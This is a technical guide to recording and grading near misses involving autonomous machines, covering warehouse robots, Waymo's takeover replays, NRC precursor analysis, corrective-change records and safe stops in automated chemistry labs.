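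Every entry for a stop should therefore include the hardest braking, how quickly it built up, and what happened to passengers, loads and anyone following. The warehouse robot brakes at about 0.15 g, so an unstrapped load will slide if the coefficient of friction beneath it is below about 0.15, as it could be on a wet or oily surface.

Comparing the actual braking with the braking required also shows whether the robot stopped harder than necessary. At 1.2 m, the robot needed most of its available braking. If the scanner had detected the worker at 2.4 m, braking at 0.54 m/s² after the delay would have been enough, and the same full-force stop would have been almost three times as hard as necessary.

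## How bad could it have been?

The warehouse robot hurt nobody, and the same is true of the machines in almost every other entry, so the actual outcome does little to help a reviewer decide which near misses to deal with first. The reviewer needs to record two judgements as well as the outcome, and keep all three separate.

| Judgement | Warehouse entry |
|---|---|
| Actual outcome | No contact; the robot stopped 0.15 m from the worker |
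| Worst credible outcome | The robot hits the worker at 1.5 m/s; the worker falls and breaks a bone |
| Probability of harm given the event | How often an event that began this way would injure someone |

"Credible" limits the second judgement to failures that have happened at this site or a similar one. Without that limit, a reviewer could imagine a death in nearly every event involving a heavy machine and give them all the top grade. Contact speed also matters a great deal. The robot with the heavy pallet in the section on context would have hit the worker at 0.3 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, it would have had 25 times as much energy.

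If a site merges the last two judgements into a single "severity" score, a remote chance of a broken hip can get the same score as a near-certain bruise, even though they call for different responses.

### Replaying the event without the intervention

A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. One way to make it is to replay the event in a simulator:

1. Restore the recorded positions, speeds, sensor data and software version.
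2. Replay the event with the stop included, and check that the simulated robot also ends up 0.15 m from the worker.
3. Remove the stop and let the intended action continue.
4. Model how the people nearby would have reacted.
5. Repeat with faster and slower reactions, and report the range of results.

The second step is easy to skip, but it is the only one with a known right answer. If the simulated robot stops 0.30 m away, its brakes are better than the real robot's, and nobody should rely on the later steps until the simulated brakes match the real ones.

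In a simulation without the stop, the warehouse robot reaches the worker after 0.8 s if the worker stands still, as they did in the recording. But the worker may have stood still because the robot was visibly slowing down. Once the simulation changes what the robot does, the recording no longer reliably shows how the people around it would behave.

The result then depends heavily on the assumed reaction times. Suppose that workers who notice a robot at this distance take between 0.4 and 1.2 s to get out of its way, with all times in that range equally likely. Half would be too late. That share would rise to three-quarters if everyone were 0.2 s slower and fall to a quarter if everyone were 0.2 s faster. Few sites know their workers' reaction times to within 0.2 s, so most can say only that between a quarter and three-quarters of workers would be too late.

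### What Waymo's replays found

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, all Waymo employees, applied this method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a test driver at the wheel. For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's motion just before the driver stepped in, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced that path with a model of how a person would have tried to avoid the collision.

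They explain the need for the model with a hypothetical case. A self-driving car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps the speed up. In the replay, without the takeover, the car slows down and the vehicle behind runs into it, because that vehicle had no reason to brake in the real event. A real driver would probably have braked when the car ahead slowed.

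More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The paper lists 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, and grades them with the severity classes of ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics.

| Expected harm | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected (S0) | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag (S1) | 1 | 8 |
| Some chance of injury, airbag in at least one vehicle (S1) | 3 | 5 |
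| Severe or life-threatening injury (S2 and S3) | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 17 contacts that might have injured someone occurred in simulation, and a crash register would have missed most of these. This is a strong argument for replaying takeovers.

The last row shows no severe contacts in 6.1 million miles, but the true rate could still be as high as one every 2 million miles at 95% confidence. The worst case, a simulated collision with a car turning left across the Waymo's path, was close to the boundary between S1 and S2. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used a single predicted reaction for each situation, although they note that people's response times vary and can determine whether there is a collision. A slightly slower reaction might have moved an event into a higher class.

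One of their cases shows how much a single assumption can affect the result. Late at night, a Waymo met a car driving the wrong way in its lane. In the replay, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. An alert driver might have missed the Waymo. The researchers chose the cautious assumption and stated it openly, so readers can disagree with it.

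The replays used the software that each car was running at the time. Newer software already incorporated lessons from the same takeovers, so using it would have made the original events look safer than they were. A ledger should likewise grade each event based on the software that was running when it happened.

The 2019 results are weak evidence about Waymo's present cars, and simulators are much faster now, but speed doesn't make a replay trustworthy. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving models on recorded traffic and tested whether the models' internal calculations contained predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. The models did well in simulation overall, but in near-collisions they often failed to make those predictions in time. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, although emptier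 roads should be easier. These were research models, and commercial systems may do better. But a simulated car, like a real one, may avoid a collision by luck, and changing a scene can change the driving for reasons unrelated to the danger.

### Can a developer explain its near misses away?

A company that runs its own replays also chooses the assumptions. If it makes the simulated pedestrian a little more alert, a near miss looks harmless. Even an honest company can understate the danger, because its simulator and planner may contain the same wrong estimate of how well the brakes work. The replay then repeats the planner's mistake and appears to confirm that the planner was right. Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

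Physical tests help, but only partly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company uses closed-course driving to check its simulator's assumptions about the car, and considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself for deciding whether a car is ready. A test track can show how quickly a car brakes, but it is much less useful for finding out how a tired stranger reacts to the car.

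California requires companies to report takeovers after system failures, whatever their simulations predict. The California DMV can also ask for evidence from up to 30 s before such a takeover, including camera footage, distances and speeds, and the braking and steering commands the system issued. An outside engineer could use that evidence to check part of a company's replay.

A ledger can follow the same principle by letting a simulation change an entry's grade but never remove the entry. Someone outside the planner's team should also choose the range of human reactions before anyone sees the results.

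### Precursor analysis

Many sites have no simulator that can replay a near miss. They can instead use precursor analysis, which needs only an estimate of how often each barrier fails.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began analyzing precursors after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A precursor is an event that could have been the first part of a worse accident. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor at 1 in a million and for a "significant" precursor at 1 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on its list is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have cracks and other damage at the top of its reactor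 vessel, along with possible faults in its emergency cooling. The core was not damaged, but the NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

In this method, a barrier that worked is still assigned its ordinary chance of failing. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, calls this the "failure memory approach". If analysts instead set that chance to zero because the barrier worked, they would calculate zero risk for every near miss.

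In the warehouse, the planner had already failed, so it doesn't enter the calculation. Suppose, with invented values, that the scanner fails once in 1,000 demands, the worker fails to step away half the time, and contact injures the worker one time in five:

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that the robot had no scanner and stopped because a colleague pressed a button, and that the colleague had an even chance of reacting in time.

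| | Scanner | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| The worker fails to step away | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Contact injures the worker | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| **Chance of injury** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 20** |

Both events could end with the same 0.15 m gap, but the second is 500 times as likely to injure someone. A site with 20 such events a month could expect about one injury every 42 years in the scanner case and one a month in the colleague case.

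The first number in the table needs evidence. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the site needs about 3,000 automatic stops in a row without a failure. At 50 stops a day, that would take two months, provided someone would notice if the scanner failed to react. A manufacturer's figure may be better than nothing, but it may not hold in a dusty aisle.

Barriers that the event never tested also matter. The NRC gives the example of a reactor that shuts down without needing one of its backup cooling pumps. Twenty days later the pump fails a routine test, and engineers find that it wouldn't have worked on the day of the shutdown either. Analysts have to include the broken pump in their assessment of the shutdown. In the warehouse, the 1 in 5 chance of injury might likewise depend on a bumper that cuts the motors on contact. If a test the following week shows that the bumper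 hadn't been working, and contact without it would injure someone half the time, the result becomes 1 in 4,000 and the reviewer should change the entry.

The method also shows why counting near misses can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 74 precursors at US nuclear plants between 2015 and 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing ten of the others would have reduced the count by a much larger share than the total risk.

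Nuclear analysts have a detailed risk model of each plant and decades of failure data. A warehouse has neither, so its estimates are rough, but they are still good enough to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 20 chance.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the chances works only if the barriers fail independently. Often they don't, so the failure that created the near miss is evidence about how well the remaining barriers would have worked. Suppose the planner relied on a camera and missed the worker because of dark clothing in a dim aisle. Dark cloth can also reflect laser light poorly, so the scanner may fail once in 1,000 demands on average but once in 50 for a worker dressed like this. The chance of injury would then be 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 10,000.

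Adding another barrier may help less than expected if the same fault can disable both. Two scanners that each fail once in 1,000 demands would both fail once in a million demands if their failures were independent. But if 5% of scanner failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad software update, both will fail about once in 20,000 demands, which is 50 times as often.

The NRC handbook works through a real version of this problem with three emergency diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing while running. If their failures were independent, all three would fail about once in 52,000 demands. Shared causes, such as the same maintenance mistake on each, add a chance of about 1 in 9,500, so all three are more likely to fail from a shared cause than by coincidence.

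When one generator has actually failed, the chance of losing the other two with a shared cause involved rises to about 1 in 260, or 37 times the earlier figure. This is mainly because about 0.35% of generator failures in the NRC's data involve all three machines, and any single failure might be one of those.

The NRC doesn't accept successful tests of the other two generators as a reason to lower the estimate. The grade is meant to reflect how often such a failure would spread if the same thing happened many times. Even when there is a shared weakness, the other machines will usually pass, so one good test is weak evidence of how often the failure would spread.

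When one robot's scanner fails, a reviewer should treat other scanners of the same model as less reliable when grading, even if they all pass a test the next morning. Possible shared causes include the power supplies and calibration noted in the first section, as well as software updates, cleaning routines and the technician who fitted the parts.

### Why an escape feels like safety

People who grade near misses tend to find them reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both significantly better than the one who failed.

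Further experiments tested whether this affects decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data about failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a correct probability in the ledger may not be enough, because someone can accept that the chance of injury is 1 in 20 and still act as though the danger has passed.

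On balance, the warehouse event should make its managers more worried. When a barrier works, that is some evidence that it is reliable, but usually very little. If the scanner had already worked 3,000 times out of 3,000, it has now worked 3,001 times. The planner's failure to recognise a person is much more informative.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argue in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that some kinds of near miss lead to complacency and others to action. All this research concerns escapes that depended on chance. People may be even more reassured when a scanner worked as intended, because they can point to a real success.

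Leaders can counteract the effect to some extent. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes later research by a team including Peter Madsen. NASA catalogued near misses better, and used them more, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of its projects. Other things at NASA may have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

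A simple precaution is to hide the ending from reviewers. One person prepares a clip that stops at the moment of the intervention, and the reviewer writes down the worst credible outcome and the chance of injury before learning that the robot stopped 0.15 m short. A second reviewer does the same separately. If their estimates differ by a factor of ten, the entry should include both.

### A grade that records its own uncertainty

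The NRC sorts many of its findings into four colours, with boundaries at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each boundary is ten times the last, which suits estimates that are rarely accurate to within a factor of two. Analysts must document their facts, assumptions and uncertainties, test where possible how much the main uncertainties change the result, and have a second analyst review the work.

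A warehouse can use a smaller version. The limits below are a starting point, and a laboratory would need outcomes such as fire or a toxic release.

| Chance of injury | Worst credible outcome: recoverable injury | Worst credible outcome: death or permanent disability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Medium | High |
| Above 1 in 100 | High | High |

A high grade means the machine stays out of that area until someone has dealt with the cause. A medium grade needs a named person and a deadline, and a low one can wait for the monthly review.

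The reviewer should choose the row from the top of the plausible range, because the best estimate alone doesn't show how little the site may know. For the warehouse stop, the chance of injury is 1 in 20,000 if the scanner is as reliable as expected and only a quarter of workers fail to step away. It rises to about 1 in 330 if the scanner detects dark clothing poorly and three-quarters of workers fail to step away.

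| Field | Warehouse entry |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 10,000 |
| Plausible range | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 330 |
| Grade | Medium (low on the best estimate alone) |
| Basis | Scanner: 3,000 demands without a failure; worker's reaction and injury: judgement |
| Biggest uncertainty | Whether the scanner detects dark clothing reliably |
| What would change the grade | A test of the scanner with dark clothing; a failed bumper test |
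| Reviewers | Two, working separately, before seeing the outcome |

The fifth row is the most useful because it identifies an easy test. An engineer can dress a mannequin in dark overalls and put it in front of the scanner a few hundred times. If the results rule out a failure rate near 1 in 50, the top of the range falls. With a failure rate of 1 in 150, for example, the top of the range would be 1 in 1,000, which is on the boundary between low and medium.

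Sometimes a reviewer can't give a range, perhaps because the robot is new and nobody knows how often its safeguards fail. The reviewer should then record "unknown", and the site should treat the grade as medium or higher until it has evidence. If "unknown" led to a low grade, the machines that people understood least would get the least attention. When new evidence changes a grade, the site should keep the old one in the entry with its date and reasons, so that later readers can see whether the site tends to guess too high or too low.

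## How is a corrective change recorded and checked?

A medium grade means that the warehouse stop is assigned to a named person with a deadline. That person has to work out why the planner missed the worker, choose a corrective change, and show that the change worked. A wrong diagnosis can easily go unnoticed, because if the aisle happens to have no more near misses for a month, the entry will look like a success even though the change fixed the wrong thing.

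### The immediate cause and the conditions behind it

The immediate cause is the failure that led directly to the event. The conditions are whatever made that failure likely, and they usually remain after the event.

An accident in Estonia shows the difference. At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The immediate cause was that the robot's software misread the signal. La Nación's *Un colectivo chocó con un robot repartidor y varios pasajeros resultaron heridos* reports that, according to Starship, it was dark, an illuminated advertisement was behind the traffic light, and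 the pedestrian and car signals were in the same line of sight. The company's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, added that the robot's light sensitivity had not been working properly.

Starship can use these conditions to identify other crossings to check, namely those with bright advertising behind the signals. The conditions also help explain why a good record at this junction gave little assurance of safety. Robots had crossed it successfully more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). Even if the conditions had been the same every time, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 1,300 at 95% confidence. But many of those crossings presumably took place in daylight. Estonia's clocks had gone back the day before the accident, so 6 p.m. was darker than it had been the previous week.

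The video La Nación describes also points to a second fault. The robot braked twice on the crossing, and the bus hit it after the second stop. Better signal recognition would not keep a robot from stopping in front of traffic, so an investigator should record that fault on its own line in the ledger.

Suppose the saved clip from the warehouse shows a worker in dark overalls under a broken lamp. The worker is visible in the camera image but missing from the planner's list of objects, so the immediate cause is a recognition failure. The conditions include the lamp, the overalls, a speed limit of 1.5 m/s in an aisle that people use, and a scanner that stops the robot only when something comes within 1.2 m. For each condition, the investigator can ask whether the event would have happened without it. The investigator can also ask why nobody had replaced the lamp.

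### Separating what was measured from what was inferred

The investigator knows that the software missed the worker, but is only guessing that the dark overalls were the reason. An entry that mixes the two can lead readers to accept the guess as fact. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, studied this problem in an AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, that writes control programs for a simulated robot arm and revises them when they fail. In one run, the gripper missed a drawer handle and closed on air. The control software reported only that the gripper had closed, and the model diagnosed a jammed drawer. It then gave up on a second task with that drawer because of the same diagnosis.

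Sun and colleagues added a log that a separate program writes from sensor data after each failed run. Each line is labeled with its source, which can be the robot's own readings, a depth image or an inference. After a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, for example, the log recorded that the jaws had closed to 4.0 mm (a reading) and that the nearest surface was another 2.6 cm ahead (a depth image). It listed the diagnosis of an empty grasp separately, as an inference.

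The log ends with the final state of each object. In one task, the arm put a bottle in a basket but the task still failed, and the model originally attributed the failure to a physical limit. The log showed that the bottle had reached the basket, so the placement had worked. The model reread the instruction, found that it had moved the wrong object, and placed a can instead. Success from new starting positions rose from 0% to 98%.

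The second addition limited which repairs the model could save for later tasks. The program behind a repair had to succeed from at least 8 of 15 starting positions, and a fresh copy of the model had to reproduce the repair from its description. The table shows what each part contributed on 60 tasks. "Final success" includes a second attempt at tasks that had gone badly.

| Version | First-attempt success | Final success | Tasks wrongly judged impossible |
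|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 61.3% | 70.1% | 19.5 |
| Check on repairs only | 54.0% | 81.3% | 16 |
| Full log only | 72.2% | 80.8% | Not reported |
| Check, plus log of actions | 76.9% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Check, plus log of actions and final states | 80.2% | 86.9% | 8.5 |

The log improved the diagnoses. The check did little for them, but it kept bad lessons out of the shared library, and second attempts went better. The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain than the overall gain, because two runs of the original method scored 63.6% and 76.6%. The experiments covered only one model, in simulation. Even with the log, the model labelled one task, assembling a nut, as impossible.

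Deleting a wrong diagnosis was not enough to undo its effects. On seven tasks that the model always failed, Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote its claims that the tasks were impossible and required it to try three different strategies. The model succeeded in 9 of 350 trials, compared with 342 when they gave it strategies written by a stronger model.

In the warehouse case, the equivalent of "the drawer is jammed" would be "the worker stepped out suddenly", a plausible explanation that gives nobody anything to fix. If the entry labels its evidence, the claim is easy to check against the scanner data, which would show whether the worker had moved.

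### Which changes are strongest?

Safety engineers rank changes using the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, then reducing it, then adding automatic protection, and last relying on rules, warnings and training. One way to compare the options for the warehouse is to ask how close the robot would come to a stationary worker if the planner missed one again.

| Change | How it helps | Gap if the planner fails again |
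|---|---|---|
| Keep people out while robots use the aisle | Removes the hazard | No worker in the aisle |
| Limit speed there to 1.0 m/s | Reduces the hazard | 0.67 m |
| Lengthen the scanner's stop zone to 2.0 m | Strengthens a barrier | 0.95 m |
| Replace the lamp; retrain the recognition software | Makes the failure rarer | 0.15 m |
| Retrain staff to watch for robots | Relies on people | 0.15 m |

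The longer zone leaves a bigger gap than the speed limit, but only if the scanner works. If the scanner fails, a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s hits the worker with 44% of the energy it would have at 1.5 m/s. The main argument for the ranking is that a change near the top still helps when something further down has failed. Training ranks last because people forget, change jobs and get tired, and because a worker facing away from the robot can't use what they have learned.

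This support comes from reasoning about how each change works, so it doesn't settle every case. For example, closing the aisle is a weak measure if workers duck under the chain to save time. A site can also combine changes, for instance by limiting the speed the same day and lifting the limit once the longer zone has passed its tests. The entry should then record an end date for the limit and a condition for lifting it, or someone will eventually remove it because it slows the robots down.

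### The change record

Each change needs its own set of fields, even when several follow from one event. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Scanner zone | Recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis about the cause | A 1.2 m zone leaves too little room at full speed | The software misses people in dark clothes in dim light |
| Change | Stop zone of 2.0 m | Retraining with staged images of dark clothes in dim light |
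| Old and new version | Settings 7 → 8 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
| Owner | Site safety engineer | Lead recognition engineer |
| Date | 1 day after the event | 30 days after the event |
| Test that reproduces the event | Mannequin in dark overalls, with the planner's detection switched off | Saved images of the event; same mannequin, detection on |
| Side effects to look for | Extra stops for shelves; queues of robots | People in other clothes or postures missed; boxes labelled as people |
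| Result | 450 staged stops, smallest gap 0.93 m | No misses in 600 encounters with people |
| Reason if nothing changed | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The hypothesis should be specific enough for a test to disprove it. "Recognition error" is too vague because it would fit almost anything, but "misses people in dark clothes in dim light" can be tested. If the old software also misses a mannequin in a bright jacket under a working lamp, the hypothesis is false and the new training images probably won't help.

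The 450 staged stops also tested whether the scanner detects dark clothing, which was the biggest uncertainty in the grade. None of the stops failed, so the failure rate is unlikely to exceed 1 in 150. This lowers the entry to the boundary between medium and low.

The last field matters most for the change the site rejected. Closing the aisle to people would have been the strongest option, so the entry should explain why the site didn't do it. A good reason might be "workers collect goods there every few minutes; reconsider after another medium or high entry". "Not practical" is too vague for a later reader to tell whether it still holds.

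### Turning the near miss into a test

A regression test checks that a new version of a system hasn't brought back an old fault. A near miss supplies a ready-made one:

1. Run the old software on the saved images and confirm that it misses the worker.
2. Run the new software on the same images.
3. Vary the light, clothing, posture and distance, and run both versions again.
4. Repeat the most important cases with a real robot and a mannequin.
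5. Keep the test and run it on every later version.

People tend to skip the first step, which is to run the old software on the replay. If the old software detects the worker, the test hasn't reproduced the event, and a pass by the new software doesn't show that the change fixed the fault. The clock or the map may have been different in the replay, or the fault may occur only some of the time.

Engineers shouldn't retrain the software on the images they will use to test it, because a model can learn to recognise one worker under one lamp without getting better at recognising people in the dark. The site should also stage its permanent test footage before it deletes the original clip.

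### How long to wait before calling it fixed

A set exposure is an amount of operation that the team chooses before it looks at the results. Suppose the old software missed a person once in every 200 encounters. If the retraining had no effect, the robots would still have a 37% chance of completing the next 200 encounters without a miss. Over 600 encounters, that chance falls to 5%, which is where the figure in the table comes from. The general rule is to wait for about three times the exposure that used to include one event on average.

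The team should measure near misses per encounter with a person rather than per hour. If workers start avoiding the aisle because the robot frightened them, near misses per hour will fall even if the software is no better.

One change can also hide the failure of another. The site's rule requires an entry when a stop for a person needs more than half of the available braking. With a 2.0 m zone, a full-speed stop for a stationary worker needs only 44%, so the planner could miss as many people as before without any stop crossing that limit. The site therefore has to judge the recognition software by how often the scanner stopped the robot while the planner's proposed path still led toward someone.

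### Changes to learned policies

Lengthening the scanner's zone changes one number, but retraining a neural network can change millions, and nobody can tell from reading them what else will behave differently. The overall pass rate can hide new failures. If the old version passed 90 of 100 saved near misses and the new one passes 94, the new version may have fixed eight cases and broken four. The record should identify each case that the new version broke.

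Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, give an example of how badly retraining can go wrong. They simulated robots that learn from several people in turn, with each person played by a program with fixed preferences. A robot starts by imitating 200 demonstrations. Each simulated person then reviews ten attempts and corrects whatever conflicts with their preferences. After each person's turn, the robot retrains on a mixture of the new corrections, older corrections and the original demonstrations.

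In one task, an arm with three joints put objects on a shelf. It succeeded in 92% of attempts before any corrections, 60% after corrections from two users with workable preferences, and 33% when a third user kept placing objects off the shelf. The networks were small and larger ones may do better, but a site can't assume that sensible corrections will improve a robot.

The simplest way to undo a harmful correction is to restore the version before it, but that also discards everything the robot has learned since. OopsieRecover avoids this problem by keeping a correction in a separate program that an engineer can delete. When corrections are part of the network itself, removing one person's influence is much harder.

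### A log for removing one person's corrections

Pathak and Krishna compare two ways of correcting a robot. A person can take over completely, or they can nudge the robot so that it does something between its own choice and theirs. The formula for a nudge is

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × person's preferred action

The number α is the strength of the correction, from just above 0 to 1, and a value of 1 amounts to a takeover. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes 1.5 m/s, the person wants 0.5 m/s, and α is 0.3:

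0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2 m/s

The robot then trains on 1.2 m/s, although the person wanted it to go much slower. The recorded speed also depends on earlier users' corrections. If a previous user had already taught the robot to propose 1.0 m/s, the same person, wanting the same speed as before, would have produced a record of 0.85 m/s.

After each session, the log stores:

- the user's identity and the time of the session
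- every correction, paired with what the robot would have done by itself
- the number of training steps and the random seed, so that an engineer can repeat the update exactly
- a copy of the policy from before the update

To remove one user's influence, an engineer loads the copy saved before that user's first session, then repeats all the later training sessions except that user's, in their original order and with the same seeds. Pathak and Krishna call this replay. They compared the result with a robot trained from the start without that user, which they could produce in simulation.

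With takeovers, replay came as close to the target robot as random variation in training allows. The more obvious method, deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one go, ended about 30% farther from the target than random variation explains in a simulated delivery task. This was mainly because it lost the order of the sessions, and the last sessions have the most effect on what the robot does.

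With nudges, replay failed over much of the range. At α = 0.3, its final distance from the target was 1.5 times what random variation explains in the delivery task and 1.7 times with the arm. The other users' recorded actions contained part of the robot's own action, which the removed user had shaped. The removed user had also changed which situations the others saw and corrected, so no log could include the corrections they would have made in other situations.

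Deleting a harmful user's corrections undoes their effect more fully than simply continuing without that user. In the delivery task, a harmful user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, raising its use of that gap by 66 percentage points. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, 10 points of that increase remained because the robot was still training on the old corrections. When Pathak and Krishna deleted those corrections from the training data, 1 point remained.

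The log is less useful for assigning blame. It could be used to identify a single clearly harmful user in 85% to 95% of runs, but with six ordinary users, ranking their influence from the log was no better than counting each person's corrections. Keeping the log also creates a privacy problem, because it and the later copies of the policy still contain information from the person who asked to leave. Pathak and Krishna advise deleting both once the replay is finished.

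People are less consistent than these programs, so replay may work less well outside simulation. The results are still a good reason to make safety corrections by full takeover where that is safe, and to save the order and seeds of every update, since a site can't recover these later from the corrections alone.

### What Waymo and Starship promised and what they documented

A problem can recur after a change that seemed to fix it, as happened with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. On May 18, 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled its fleet, updated the software and began returning to freeways on July 29. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Route 101.

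According to Freedom Bunker, the recall filing said the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car recognises the zone but gives more weight to avoiding something else, better recognition won't keep it out. A change record would therefore treat the two causes separately, with a test for each, so that reviewers could tell from the November events which repair had failed.

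The recurrence shows that the update wasn't sufficient, but the update may still have helped. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it, and the published accounts don't include those numbers.

The California DMV's November 11 order barring Waymo from freeways has no end date. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide whether the cars can return. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, which the order did not require, and it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

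Those conditions are better than another promise because they require evidence that the change works, but the published version doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. Tests with a specialist at the wheel could supply some of those closures if Waymo counts every takeover near a closure as a possible entry.

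After the Tallinn accident, Starship quickly routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record. That removes the hazard at one crossing but not at others with similar lights. As a lasting fix, Aaviksoo promised improvements, mainly to software, and said the company would share its findings with the public and the police, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*.

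| Field | Waymo | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cause | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Darkness, bright advertisement, aligned signals, faulty light sensitivity |
| Immediate measure | No freeway rides | No robots at that junction |
| Lasting change | Software update by July; further corrections due | Software improvements promised |
| Test that reproduces the event | None reported | None reported |
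| Result | Cars entered another closure in November | None reported |

Both companies may have much fuller internal records. In Starship's case, a convincing public entry would include the new software version and its performance after dark at crossings with lit advertisements behind the signals. It would also include what the robot now does if it becomes uncertain halfway across, because better signal recognition alone would not prevent it from stopping in front of a bus.

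## What is different in an automated laboratory?

A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and measures experiments in a loop, while people set the goal and deal with exceptions. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an AI agent tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction. The platform, RoboChem-Flex, consists of pumps, sample-handling robots and a reactor through which the chemicals flow. After each experiment, an instrument measured the product, and a statistical method, Bayesian optimisation, used the results so far to pick the next combination of ingredients, light and reaction time. Measurements arrived roughly every hour, and the work continued unattended overnight. Over 23 experiments, the best yield rose from 30% to 59%.

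The warehouse robot went from danger to safety in 1.2 s, and it was safe once it stopped moving. In a laboratory, a reaction can become dangerous gradually over hours, and turning everything off may be the worst response. A laboratory machine can also make every movement correctly and still create a hazard if it picks up the wrong bottle.

### Why stopping can be unsafe

Many reactions release heat, which a cooling system removes as fast as the reaction produces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flask holds a litre of solvent that needs 2 kJ to warm by 1 °C, and that the reaction releases 50 W. If a safety program shuts down everything, including the cooling, the flask warms at

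50 W ÷ 2,000 J/°C = 0.025 °C per second, or 1.5 °C a minute

The flask starts at 25 °C and the solvent boils at 70 °C, so at a steady rate it would take 30 minutes to boil. But reactions speed up as they warm. A common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles every 10 °C, and there are 4.5 such steps between 25 and 70 °C. The time to boiling is then

10 ÷ (1.5 × ln 2) × (1 − 2^−4.5) ≈ 9 minutes

A chemist who lives 20 minutes away would arrive in time on the first estimate but not on the second. Neither estimate includes the effects of heat escaping into the room or of the reaction using up its ingredients, both of which would slow the rise.

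Stopping the stirrer can cause a different problem if a pump keeps adding an ingredient to the flask. The ingredient can collect without reacting. When someone restarts the stirrer, all of the ingredient mixes in at once, and the reaction may release its heat in a burst.

For a reaction like this, a safe stop therefore leaves some equipment on.

| Equipment | Safe stop | Danger if the system does the opposite |
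|---|---|---|
| Pump adding ingredients | Off, before anything else | More material to react |
| Heater | Off | Faster reaction |
| Cooling | On | Runaway heating |
| Stirrer | On | Hot spots and unmixed ingredients |
| Fume hood | On | Vapour collects |

The chemist who plans a run should write down its safe state before the run starts. The cooling, stirrer and hood also need a power supply that an emergency stop doesn't cut.

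Limiting the amount of material is a stronger protection. For high-temperature work, *Safe-SDL* recommends designs in which the temperature stays within what the materials can withstand even if cooling fails completely. In the example, if the unreacted ingredients could release only 60 kJ, the flask could warm by at most 30 °C, to 55 °C, and the solvent wouldn't boil however long the cooling was off.

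### The extra fields

A laboratory entry needs the fields from earlier sections plus the following.

| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and amounts | Each substance, its container's identity code, and the quantity left | Sets the most heat or vapour the event could release |
| Hazard class | Flammable, toxic, corrosive, infectious and so on, for the mixture as well as its ingredients | A reaction can turn safe ingredients into a dangerous mixture |
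| Process stage | Step reached, time since the last addition, next planned step | The same fault may be harmless before mixing and serious afterwards |
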